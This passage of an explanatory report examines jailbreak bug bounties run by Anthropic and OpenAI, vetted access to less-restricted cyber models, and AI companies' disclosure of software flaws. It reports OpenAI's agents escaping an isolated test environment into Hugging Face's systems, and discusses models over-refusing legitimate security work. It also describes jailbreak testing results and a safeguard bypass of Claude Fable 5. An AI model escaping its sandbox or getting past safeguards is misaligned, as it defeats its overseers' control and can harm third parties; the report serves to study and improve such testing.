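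Anthropic then built a less restrictive version that needed less computing power and tested it with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised refusals of harmless requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but increased computing use by 23.7%. Such tests are good for measuring how a safeguard handles known attacks. To look for new ones, Anthropic opened the system to the public.

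The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Two days in, Anthropic added a $10,000 prize for the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and one of them, a team of two people, had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entry borderline universal and paid $55,000 in total, more than it had promised.

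Anthropic reported that 339 people took part and spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. This count of participants seems to leave out anyone who failed the first question, because Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing it.

Two features of the challenge favored the attackers. An automated grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated the classifiers. The test proved that the system could be broken, but it probably exaggerated how easy that would be in practice.

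In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) offered up to $25,000 for attacks on a newer version. The round ended on May 18, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a program with no closing date for its new model, Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), that program pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers it elicits are. Accepted testers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live safeguards. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring notices the attacks.

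### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run its programs similarly but has published much less about them. The first covered ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI took applications from July 17, 2025 and began testing on July 29. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its questions on biology and chemistry, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts.

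OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and number of questions for the next model, but for full success the prompt now also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation, the automated checks that flag suspicious chats. This condition is reasonable if OpenAI acts on the flags. Applicants had to give their name, affiliation, track record and a 150-word plan. They also needed an existing ChatGPT account, so a researcher whom OpenAI had banned would apparently be excluded.

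The GPT-5.5 round in 2026 cut the questions to five and limited testing to the desktop version of Codex. Applications were open from April 23 to June 22, and testing was scheduled from April 28 to July 27, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. Before the round ended, OpenAI (2026) made it a permanent program, raised the prize to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Since July 27 only GPT-5.6 has been in scope.

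All the OpenAI rounds required a nondisclosure agreement. The table compares the programs, with the outcomes that each company gave in its own announcements.

| Program | Top prize | Who could enter | Announced outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | $15,000 | Invited applicants | 183 people, over 3,000 hours, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | $20,000 | Anyone | 339 people, about 3,700 hours, one universal jailbreak |
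| Anthropic, May 2025 | $25,000 | Invited applicants | None |
| Anthropic, ongoing (terms of March 2026) | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | None |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | $25,000 | Invited and accepted applicants | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | $25,000 | Invited and accepted applicants | None |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000, later $50,000 | Invited and accepted applicants | None |
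| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, from July 2026 | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | None |

Anthropic's current program pays for every new universal jailbreak, while OpenAI's first three rounds promised the full prize only to the first tester to find one. After that, other testers could receive only smaller, discretionary awards, so they had little reason to look for a second weakness. The rule does not appear in OpenAI's July 2026 notice, so OpenAI may have dropped it.

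### What a round without a winner is worth

One universal jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but a testing round in which nobody finds one is harder to interpret. The safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have been too few, too inexperienced or too short of time.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. In the public challenge, testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. Suppose that this was the true average, and that every hour of testing was equally likely to produce one. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then

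P(none) = e^(−t/3,700)

If the prototype had been exactly as easy to break as the later version, it would still have had a 44% chance of surviving the 3,000 hours that testers spent on it. Reducing the chance of missing such a weakness to 5% would take about 11,100 hours of testing, three times as many as in the public challenge.

The formula is only a guide, since an average based on one success is very uncertain. The 3,700-hour result is consistent with a true average anywhere from roughly 700 hours to well over 100,000. Hours of testing are also not equally productive. All four successful entries came at the end of the week, which suggests that people learn how a safeguard behaves as they go, and that one person working for 100 hours may get further than 100 people working for one hour each.

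It is also hard to select testers for skill. At DEF CON, a man with 30 years in the software industry and 20 years of hacking contests told CyberScoop that he was often stumped. A company that recruits by security experience may miss some of the people who are best at writing prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

The prizes may also be too small to buy much time. At 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak, a $25,000 prize pays less than $7 an hour, and a $50,000 prize about $13.50. A freelancer working for the money would enter only if she thought she was much better than average, so companies are relying on people with that level of skill and on people who enjoy the work.

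In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a firm that runs paid contests in attacking AI, held an open contest on AI agents with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Contestants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 anonymous models, about six times the number of chats in Anthropic's public challenge. They succeeded about 62,000 times, for prizes totaling $171,800. Gray Swan published the success rates and a ranking of the winners. The overall success rate of about 3% is not comparable with Anthropic's results because the contest covered many kinds of misbehavior by agents.

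### Claude Fable 5 and the narrow jailbreak

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran an external bounty of more than 1,000 hours that found no universal jailbreak, SecurityWeek reported. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers also spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 without finding one, according to Quartz (2026). By the formula above, a safeguard as weak as the one in the public challenge would survive 1,000 hours of testing 76% of the time, so the bounty alone would be weak evidence of a stronger safeguard. The government testers' hours add much more evidence.

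Anthropic released the model on June 9. Within three days, the US government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around its safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone until the controls ended on June 30.

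Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argued that the bypass was minor because several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same vulnerabilities, and all the models the company tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless coding requests. The company added that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

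The bounty result was accurate, because Amazon's technique was not universal. But Willison had complained in February 2025 that a jailbreak working on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. On the evidence Anthropic gave, he was right that a test should also report narrow jailbreaks, and Anthropic was right that this gap did little harm. If Anthropic had published the number and seriousness of the narrow jailbreaks its bounty found, officials could have compared Amazon's report with them.

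Other outsiders also said they had broken Fable 5. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, which runs a rival bounty for AI flaws, tried its stock of known jailbreaks on the first day and found that 11 worked, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. 0DIN sells its knowledge of such attacks and benefits from publicity about them, but a firm trying only to alarm people would be unlikely to emphasize such large improvements. Another researcher announced a jailbreak, and SecurityWeek reported Anthropic's reply that some of the published output had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was available in public sources, but no neutral party settled the dispute.

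Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for such arguments and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic would score each cyber jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower. Anthropic also opened a program on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and its announcements do not limit the program to universal jailbreaks.

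### Entry rules and secrecy

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people write about AI risk, criticizes the companies' programs as too narrow. It objects that OpenAI's biology bounty covered one model in one product for about three months, that both companies accept only people with a track record, and that participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. OpenAI made its program permanent in July 2026, which addressed the objection about its length.

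The post's complaint about missing records is harder to answer. When its author checked OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty, the program had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the minimum. The author thought the most likely reason was that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the program, or OpenAI may have been rejecting valid reports to save money. Outsiders could not tell which, because OpenAI does not publish what it accepts and rejects. The biology bounties are even harder to judge because the number of testers is also unknown.

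The companies have good reason to keep secret any universal jailbreak for weapons questions. Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks reflects the same reasoning. A technique that is already public gets the highest score for how easily an attacker can find it, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Secrecy still matters after a fix, because a variant of an old technique may work on a new safeguard.

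That does not justify withholding the number of testers, their hours and how many succeeded. Anthropic published these figures after its public challenge in 2025, including that testers had defeated its safeguards, and gave no sign afterward that publishing them had caused trouble.

Without such figures, companies may also report selectively. If a company announces only the rounds in which nobody won, the public sees only good results, even though each announcement is true. Anthropic has done better than that by reporting a defeat of its safeguards, but it gave no outcome when it closed the May 2025 round. A company could remove the suspicion by promising, before a round opens, to publish the results on a fixed date, whatever they are.

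A company can fix what its testers find even if the results stay secret, but secret results are weaker evidence for everyone else. An independent body that saw the full record could help outsiders judge the safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but that judgment would carry more weight if the center published its own findings.

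The entry rules are easier to defend than the missing figures. Open access to a test about biological weapons would attract people who want the answers, and checking thousands of weak reports takes time. The post suggests letting newcomers prove themselves in a practice environment that contains nothing sensitive, with an AI grading their attempts. Anthropic's challenge already used an automated grader, and a review of its records showed that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of only 0.26% of submissions. A company could train a copy of its classifiers to block some harmless subject, then invite people who get past the copy to join the real program. It would have to ask them to keep their methods private, because the same methods might work on the real classifiers.

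Under Anthropic's terms, accepted testers may say that the program exists and that they are in it, but may not discuss any jailbreak without permission, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit. Bounty hunters build careers on findings they can show to clients and employers, and these testers may have few. However, Anthropic named all the winners of its 2025 public challenge on its website.

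## Vetted access to restricted models and research contracts

Many researchers now depend on AI companies for tools, as well as for payment and permission to test. They use the companies' models to look for flaws, as Hacktron did with Claude in gaining access to OpenAI's code repository, but the companies limit what those models will do. If a model refuses partway through the work, the researcher has to finish by hand, switch to a weaker model or ask the company to relax the limits.

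### Why the models refuse

A researcher may ask a model to write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to break in, to prove to a vendor that the flaw is serious. An attacker would make much the same request. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model might reach the level it calls "High". A model at that level could write working attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't know about, or give real help with a stealthy break-in at a company.

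OpenAI limits such requests by screening what users type with filters outside the model and by training the model to decline. Both methods also block legitimate work. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The limits matter less to people who only want to protect their own systems. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes asking the ordinary public version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's strongest general model, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and spent another hour addressing them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). Researchers are more likely to run into refusals because they often have to show that an attack works.

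### Getting into Daybreak

OpenAI opened Daybreak, its group of security products, in May 2026 as a competitor to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to Engadget's *Daybreak is OpenAI's response to Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). One part relaxes the limits for people OpenAI has vetted, and since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models for defensive work, such as reviewing code, analyzing malware and checking that a fix holds. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for security work, including penetration testing, in which a hired team breaks into a customer's systems to show what an intruder could reach.

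Independent researchers apply for Blue through a web form. They must be at least 18 and verify their identity, and OpenAI may ask what defensive work they want to do. OpenAI weighs their identity, the risk, the intended use and their ability to help "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". At a company, an administrator has to submit the application. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

Once OpenAI approves her, she has to switch on the relaxed limits herself, and she may use Daybreak only on systems she owns or has explicit permission to test. A bounty program's published scope presumably counts as permission, so the researcher in the photo shop example could use it on the shop's live store, but Hacktron could not have used it on OpenAI's help forum, which the bounty rules excluded. OpenAI monitors the accounts, and since September individuals have had to protect theirs with a hardware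 security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. That is sensible, because anyone who stole a vetted account would also get the relaxed limits.

In August 2026 OpenAI told applicants who failed verification that nobody could retry or appeal, and that its support staff could not explain individual results. It also removed Blue access from some individuals while correcting a fault in its own verification process. It apologized and invited those it had emailed to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. The safe harbor campaign of 2024 had asked companies to offer an appeal when they close a researcher's account. OpenAI already offered one for ordinary accounts at the time, which makes the lack of an appeal here more surprising.

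Individuals cannot apply for Red at all. OpenAI says that a few may have it as exceptions, but the tier is for approved businesses.

### What a researcher on Blue has to do alone

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 10, 2026) reports the results of an internal test of how often a model carries out advanced attack requests, such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login, or gaining more control over a computer than a user should have.

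| Model and access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol through Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier security model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber through Red | 95.0% |

Out of 200 such requests, a researcher with no special access would get three completed, compared with four on Blue and 190 on Red. Blue makes little difference because it removes only the filters, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself refuses nearly all of these requests.

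The 2% figure covers only the hardest part of the work on Blue. OpenAI built the test to show how far it had reduced refusals, so it left out the code reviews and malware analysis that Blue is for. The test also measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer works. In one prompt that OpenAI printed, the user asks for a program that gets past the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, without mentioning an owner, purpose or permission. GPT-5.6 Sol refused it on Blue, which is hard to object to because someone stealing accounts would want the same program. A researcher who explained whose computer she was testing might do better than 2%, but OpenAI gave no separate rate for such requests.

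Blue does not give her a much weaker bug finder either. In OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws in a codebase, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes wrote shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did best at a hard exploit-writing task within the usual limit of 300 steps. But GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working attacks and at finding serious new flaws.

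A researcher on Blue can therefore get excellent help finding a flaw but very little help proving it, which is a problem because some bounty programs now expect a working demonstration. Experienced exploit writers can build one themselves, though more slowly, but newer ones may submit a real flaw without a demonstration and have a reviewer close the report as unproven.

The gap has since widened for individuals. At the end of November, Blue on its own still relaxed the limits on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or the newer 6.1 and 6.2 models. An independent researcher who wants fewer refusals therefore has to use an older model.

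### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic replaced its single level of access with three in October 2026. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules, and the table compares them with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Code review, malware analysis, sorting reports, checking fixes |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, proving exploits, advanced vulnerability research |
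| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Attack tests on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |

Both companies set about the same limit for individuals, stopping short of exploit writing, but Anthropic is more generous within it. Someone on Defense gets the newest models that the program covers, including Claude Mythos 5.2. The rules list bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers among Defense's intended users. They allow independent bounty work without the separate application required of a firm testing a client's systems. Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take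 a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, and anyone it turns down can apply again after seven.

Red Team access requires much more. An organization must confirm that it uses company accounts and devices, runs background checks and controls its outgoing network traffic. A testing firm also needs one proof of standing in its own name, such as full membership of an international body of security teams or a recent CVE credit. A small firm without such proof can still apply if it has existed for at least a year, publishes information about its testing services, has two testers with recognized certificates and has evidence of a recent job.

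A company can meet Red Team's proof requirement with one recent CVE, but a freelancer cannot apply even with thirty. She could set up a company and claim her next CVE in its name, but the company would also need the security controls, and the background check would be on her.

An earlier version of Anthropic's rules explained why the company turns organizations down. Anthropic considers what an organization mainly does, whether it can confirm the organization's identity, and whether someone could divert the access or compel the organization to hand it over. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The US government takes part in every review for the Specialized tier. Members of Project Glasswing move into that tier without a new review for current models, so the companies Anthropic picked first keep their lead.

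Anthropic also keeps the data of everyone in the program, unless an organization has an exemption, so that it can watch for misuse. A researcher's unfinished findings are therefore stored on Anthropic's servers, and staff may review activity that its systems flag. This matters little if she is studying a photo shop, but if she is studying Anthropic, the company could learn of her finding before she has decided how to report it.

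### The Cathedral and Hacktron contracts

OpenAI also hires outsiders to attack its own systems. In March 2025 it brought in SpecterOps, a security firm, to test its defenses continuously, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. In November 2026 it brought in two firms, both of which had recently broken into an AI company.

Hacktron had broken into OpenAI through a connection to a third-party service. In *Partnering with OpenAI*, Hacktron's chief executive, Zhang, writes that the firm's researchers will work with OpenAI's engineers, give priority to such connections, and get wider access to models through Daybreak Red. In September OpenAI had stressed that the forum was off limits, and two months later it asked the same people to look for similar weak points. A contract suits this work better than a bounty because the two sides can agree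 in advance on what the testers may access.

Cathedral, which works on cyber operations for the US military and government, had broken into Anthropic. Former staff of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting service, founded the company. Its staff tried to get in for a few days and failed. They then used AI agents, which found a route through third-party business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages, but not source code or model weights.

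Cathedral reported this through Anthropic's bounty program in early October. Anthropic replied that it had already noticed some of the activity and that Cathedral had broken the program's rules by not disclosing everything it did. It also thought Cathedral had exaggerated the danger to national security. Cathedral maintained that it had minimized its access to data, according to Inc. Russia, which summarized reporting by The Washington Post. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

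Within weeks OpenAI had hired Cathedral. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*, Cathedral's researchers are to work with OpenAI's staff during an internal security drive, using OpenAI's models to find weaknesses, test protections and check fixes.

The terms of these arrangements are mostly secret. Neither Hacktron's announcement nor the news reports on Cathedral give a fee, a length or a rule on publishing, so outsiders cannot tell whether either firm may describe a serious flaw in public or earns more for finding one. A contract can keep a finding secret permanently. Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI without one at least know that it wants silence until it has a fix and will then agree a publication date with them.

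These firms are also "independent" only in a loose sense. Investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion, according to Inc. Russia, and three federal agencies had recently given it contracts. Like a student who looks for bugs in the evenings, it is not on OpenAI's staff, but the two have little else in common.

### Whether vetting leaves defenders behind

Security companies complain that criminals face no such checks. Mark Lambert of ArmorCode, a firm Anthropic had approved, told SecurityBrief that "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". His firm benefits from making this argument, but OpenAI has conceded much of it. Help Net Security reported that within months of OpenAI's first restricted release, other companies had published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unsupervised. It also reported that OpenAI described these models' cyber skills as only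 a few months behind the best.

Vetting can still help if attackers are a few months behind, because defenders can use that time to find and fix the worst flaws first. This works only if defenders get the better models in time. The Tribune reports that OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access over six months, but that access is for organizations that protect essential services. In early December, Anthropic's Red Team reviews were taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand.

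Companies also have reason to control how people they trust use these models, because agents can cause harm by accident. During testing in 2026, OpenAI's own agents got out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took days to notice, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. No criminal was involved, and an honest researcher who leaves a less restricted agent running overnight could do the same kind of harm to a stranger. Identity checks wouldn't prevent this, but monitoring and firm limits on what the agent can reach would help. The accident is a good argument for supervising whoever uses the models, but a weaker one for admitting only organizations to the top tiers, since it happened at a large company.

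A researcher who fails the checks can download the same open model as an attacker, so the claim that vetting leaves defenders behind attackers is too strong in this respect. She does fall behind other researchers, who may report a flaw before she does. SpecterOps says that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not solved after weeks of on-and-off effort. If that is typical, a firm on Red will often report a flaw before a freelancer who needs a week to write a demonstration.

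The charge that vetting favors established firms is better supported. OpenAI lets selected security companies use its models on their clients' systems, and all sixteen that it named in August are well-known businesses, including IBM, KPMG, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* explains that the clients receive the findings but not the models. OpenAI also sells Daybreak Red Team, a product that competes with human testers and is separate from the Red tier. It uses agents to attack a customer's web applications and to check bug bounty reports, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026). A freelance tester may therefore depend on tools from a company that competes with her for clients.

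Young firms can gain access, as Hacktron and Cathedral did, but both attracted attention with intrusions that went, or allegedly went, outside a bounty program's rules. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but other researchers have probably noticed that those who stayed in scope were earning about $600 a report.

### Criticizing a company one depends on

Losing access would hurt a researcher more now than in 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found that some were already choosing milder tests for fear of a ban. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Criticism doesn't violate them, and neither company forbids it in the public guide to its program, but neither guide says that criticism will have no effect. An applicant who learns only that she failed cannot tell whether the cause was a clerical error or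 retaliation. The European code's ban on retaliation probably doesn't help her, because it protects evaluators whom a company has chosen to test its models, and she is a customer.

No researcher in these cases lost access for speaking out, and some of the evidence suggests that criticism can help. Hacktron embarrassed OpenAI and then got a contract. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests, and OpenAI says it trained the next model partly in response. Private complaints about the product seem to work, which is unsurprising because OpenAI wants it to be useful.

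When they announced their contracts, Zhang wrote that OpenAI was "setting a strong example" and Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, wrote that it was "setting an important example", according to TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'*. OpenAI also published praise for GPT-5.6-Cyber from SpecterOps, which had tested OpenAI's defenses and is now one of the sixteen partners. Companies rarely criticize a new client in a press release, so this praise is weak evidence that any of them is withholding criticism. But these firms are probably not the best source for an outside opinion of OpenAI's security.

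Competition between the AI companies gives researchers some protection. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking its rules, and its largest rival hired the firm within weeks. But if Cathedral now reports another flaw at Anthropic, people will wonder whose interests the report serves. The protection also works best for firms with several clients and cash reserves. A freelancer with one vetted account risks the most by complaining and is least likely to get an offer from a competitor.

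Some simple terms would make the dependence less worrying. A contract could let researchers publish after a fix or by a fixed date, and pay them the same whether or not they find anything embarrassing. A vetting program could give written reasons when it refuses or removes someone, and let them appeal to someone outside the company, as the safe harbor paper proposed for account bans. OpenAI could publish its terms with Cathedral and Hacktron on these points without revealing any flaws.

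## When AI companies report flaws in other people's software

AI companies now send vulnerability reports as well as receive them. Their models find flaws in browsers, operating systems and the free programs that other software depends on. The companies must decide whom to tell, how long to wait and what to do if the vendor ignores the report. Independent researchers have faced these questions for decades, mostly under vendors' rules, whereas AI companies write their own rules.

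### OpenAI's outbound rules

In June 2025, OpenAI first published rules for reporting flaws it finds in other people's software. Under the September version, *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews every finding, whether made by a person or a machine, before it leaves the company. OpenAI then writes privately to the vendor and avoids public bug trackers. It also checks whether it uses the affected software and, if so, alerts its own teams. In some circumstances it may inform bodies such as CISA without the vendor's consent.

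OpenAI sets no deadline for publicly disclosing the flaws it finds in other people's software. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it called this an "intentionally developer-friendly stance" and said it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which could take longer to fix properly. Google's Project Zero later cited the same trend in arguing for shorter deadlines, because attackers have the models too.

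OpenAI normally publishes a flaw in another company's software only with the vendor's permission. It may publish without permission if attackers are already using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or, in OpenAI's judgment, hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or if publishing is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also depart from the policy altogether. The older copy of OpenAI's bounty rules gives researchers no such exceptions, so they have to stay quiet until OpenAI's security team authorizes them to publish, even if OpenAI is slow to act on their reports.

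This difference may help explain why OpenAI says it "generally will not participate in Bug Bounty programs". OpenAI gives no reason in the policy. Joining a bounty usually means letting the vendor control publication, and OpenAI would presumably rather keep that control. Money is a less likely reason, since OpenAI estimated that one set of its findings could have earned about $1.5 million.

That set came from a test on a version of Google's kernelCTF, a program that pays for attacks on a hardened copy of Linux. OpenAI's agents took 112 hours and $32,936 to produce 21 attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the machine. The program had accepted 26 such attacks from everyone else in all of 2026. If OpenAI entered bounties regularly, it could take a large share of the money freelancers compete for.

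Staying out doesn't fully protect their income, though, because nobody else can sell a flaw that OpenAI has already reported for free. *Patch the Planet* (2026), OpenAI's June announcement of an open-source security project, describes a Firefox flaw that OpenAI reported and Mozilla fixed two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest with cash prizes. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew.

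### Fixed deadlines and flexible ones

Project Zero is stricter with vendors than OpenAI is, and Anthropic falls between them. The table compares OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* and Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Project Zero's new schedule of shrinking deadlines replaces the 90+30 policy. The times listed for Anthropic apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027. Until then it allows 90 days.

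| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publishing an unfixed flaw | Not set | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | 90 days |
| Extension | Not needed | 14 days if the vendor is making progress | 14 days if a fix will be ready by then |
| Flaws that attackers already use | May publish without consent | 7 days, with up to 7 more | 7 days, with up to 3 more |
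| Wait between a fix and full details | Not set | Usually 30 days | 30 days |

Anthropic's deadlines are shorter than Project Zero's but more flexible. Anthropic "aims" to meet them and can adjust them in unusual circumstances. It also generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who lowers a flaw's rating from high to medium gets 15 more days. Project Zero's deadline was the same for every severity rating. If a maintainer does not answer Anthropic within 15 days, the company tries an outside coordinator and then publishes when the deadline passes.

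In June 2026, the security firm VulnCheck questioned whether Anthropic would keep to its disclosure policy. Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. VulnCheck also thought that parts of the policy contradicted each other. Under one passage in the current version, Anthropic shares details with defenders as soon as a fix is out, while under another it waits 30 days after the fix. The passages are consistent if Anthropic shares a description first and the full technical details later, but a maintainer could easily misread them.

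Project Zero and Anthropic also announce flaws early, in different ways. Willis (2025) announced a trial in July in which Project Zero, within about a week of reporting a flaw, names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires. Google's Big Sleep, an AI system that looks for vulnerabilities, joined the trial. The aim was to alert companies that build on the vendor's product, because they often take a long time to pass a fix on to their own users.

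Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, a string of characters that is computed from the details but doesn't reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The hash is good evidence of what Anthropic knew, but a company that uses the flawed software gets no warning from it.

### How many flaws the models find

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By November 2, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. That share is a little high because it includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the programs' maintainers do not plan to fix.

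Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of them and fixed 629, about 12% of those reported. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. Anthropic had not passed on about 4,100 other findings that the outside firms had confirmed. It describes human review as the slowest step in its process.

OpenAI publishes fewer figures than Anthropic. It counts 1,885 findings in 65 open-source projects. OpenAI and its partners have produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is 24% of the findings, twice Anthropic's rate, but the rates are hard to compare because OpenAI's total may include findings it has not yet reported.

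Anthropic and OpenAI have both found many flaws in Firefox. An evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview led Mozilla to make 271 fixes. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found another 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, pointed out that several generations of AI models had already helped harden the browser, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). A clean result from one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will find nothing. GPT-6 Cyber also found that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than people had thought, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026).

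OpenAI's largest project so far was a search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers and all Android phones. News outlets differed on its headline figure of 948. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), CyberScoop wrote that the owners had patched everything, while TechCrunch wrote of 948 potential issues. Judging by OpenAI's research post, both outlets were wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) covers the post in detail.

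The agents found 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. They then wrote 1,169 working attacks that give an ordinary user full control of the computer. Some of these attacks used the same flaw, so OpenAI grouped them and counted 948 distinct vulnerabilities. When the project ended after ten days, the kernel's developers had fixed only 61 of them. Another 43 had patches waiting, and people were publicly discussing 299 more.

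The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown, so someone else already knew about the other 360, or 38%. That weakens the case for open-ended deadlines, because some of the people who already know may be attackers, and keeping a flaw they know about quiet for a year mostly keeps it from users. OpenAI warned that anyone with enough resources and an ordinary account on an unpatched machine should count as having full control of it.

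The project cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 per flaw. An earlier OpenAI model had managed 166 with the same system.

### Who does the fixing

Every report creates work that the software's maintainers did not ask for. Handling it is part of the job at Google or Microsoft, but many open-source projects depend on a few people, often volunteers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year.

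The curl team typically spent at least 1.5 hours on each report in 2025. At that rate, checking Anthropic's 5,087 reports would take about 7,600 hours, or a year's work for four people, not counting the time to write fixes. The real figure is probably lower, because most of the reports curl received were junk from strangers, while Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can.

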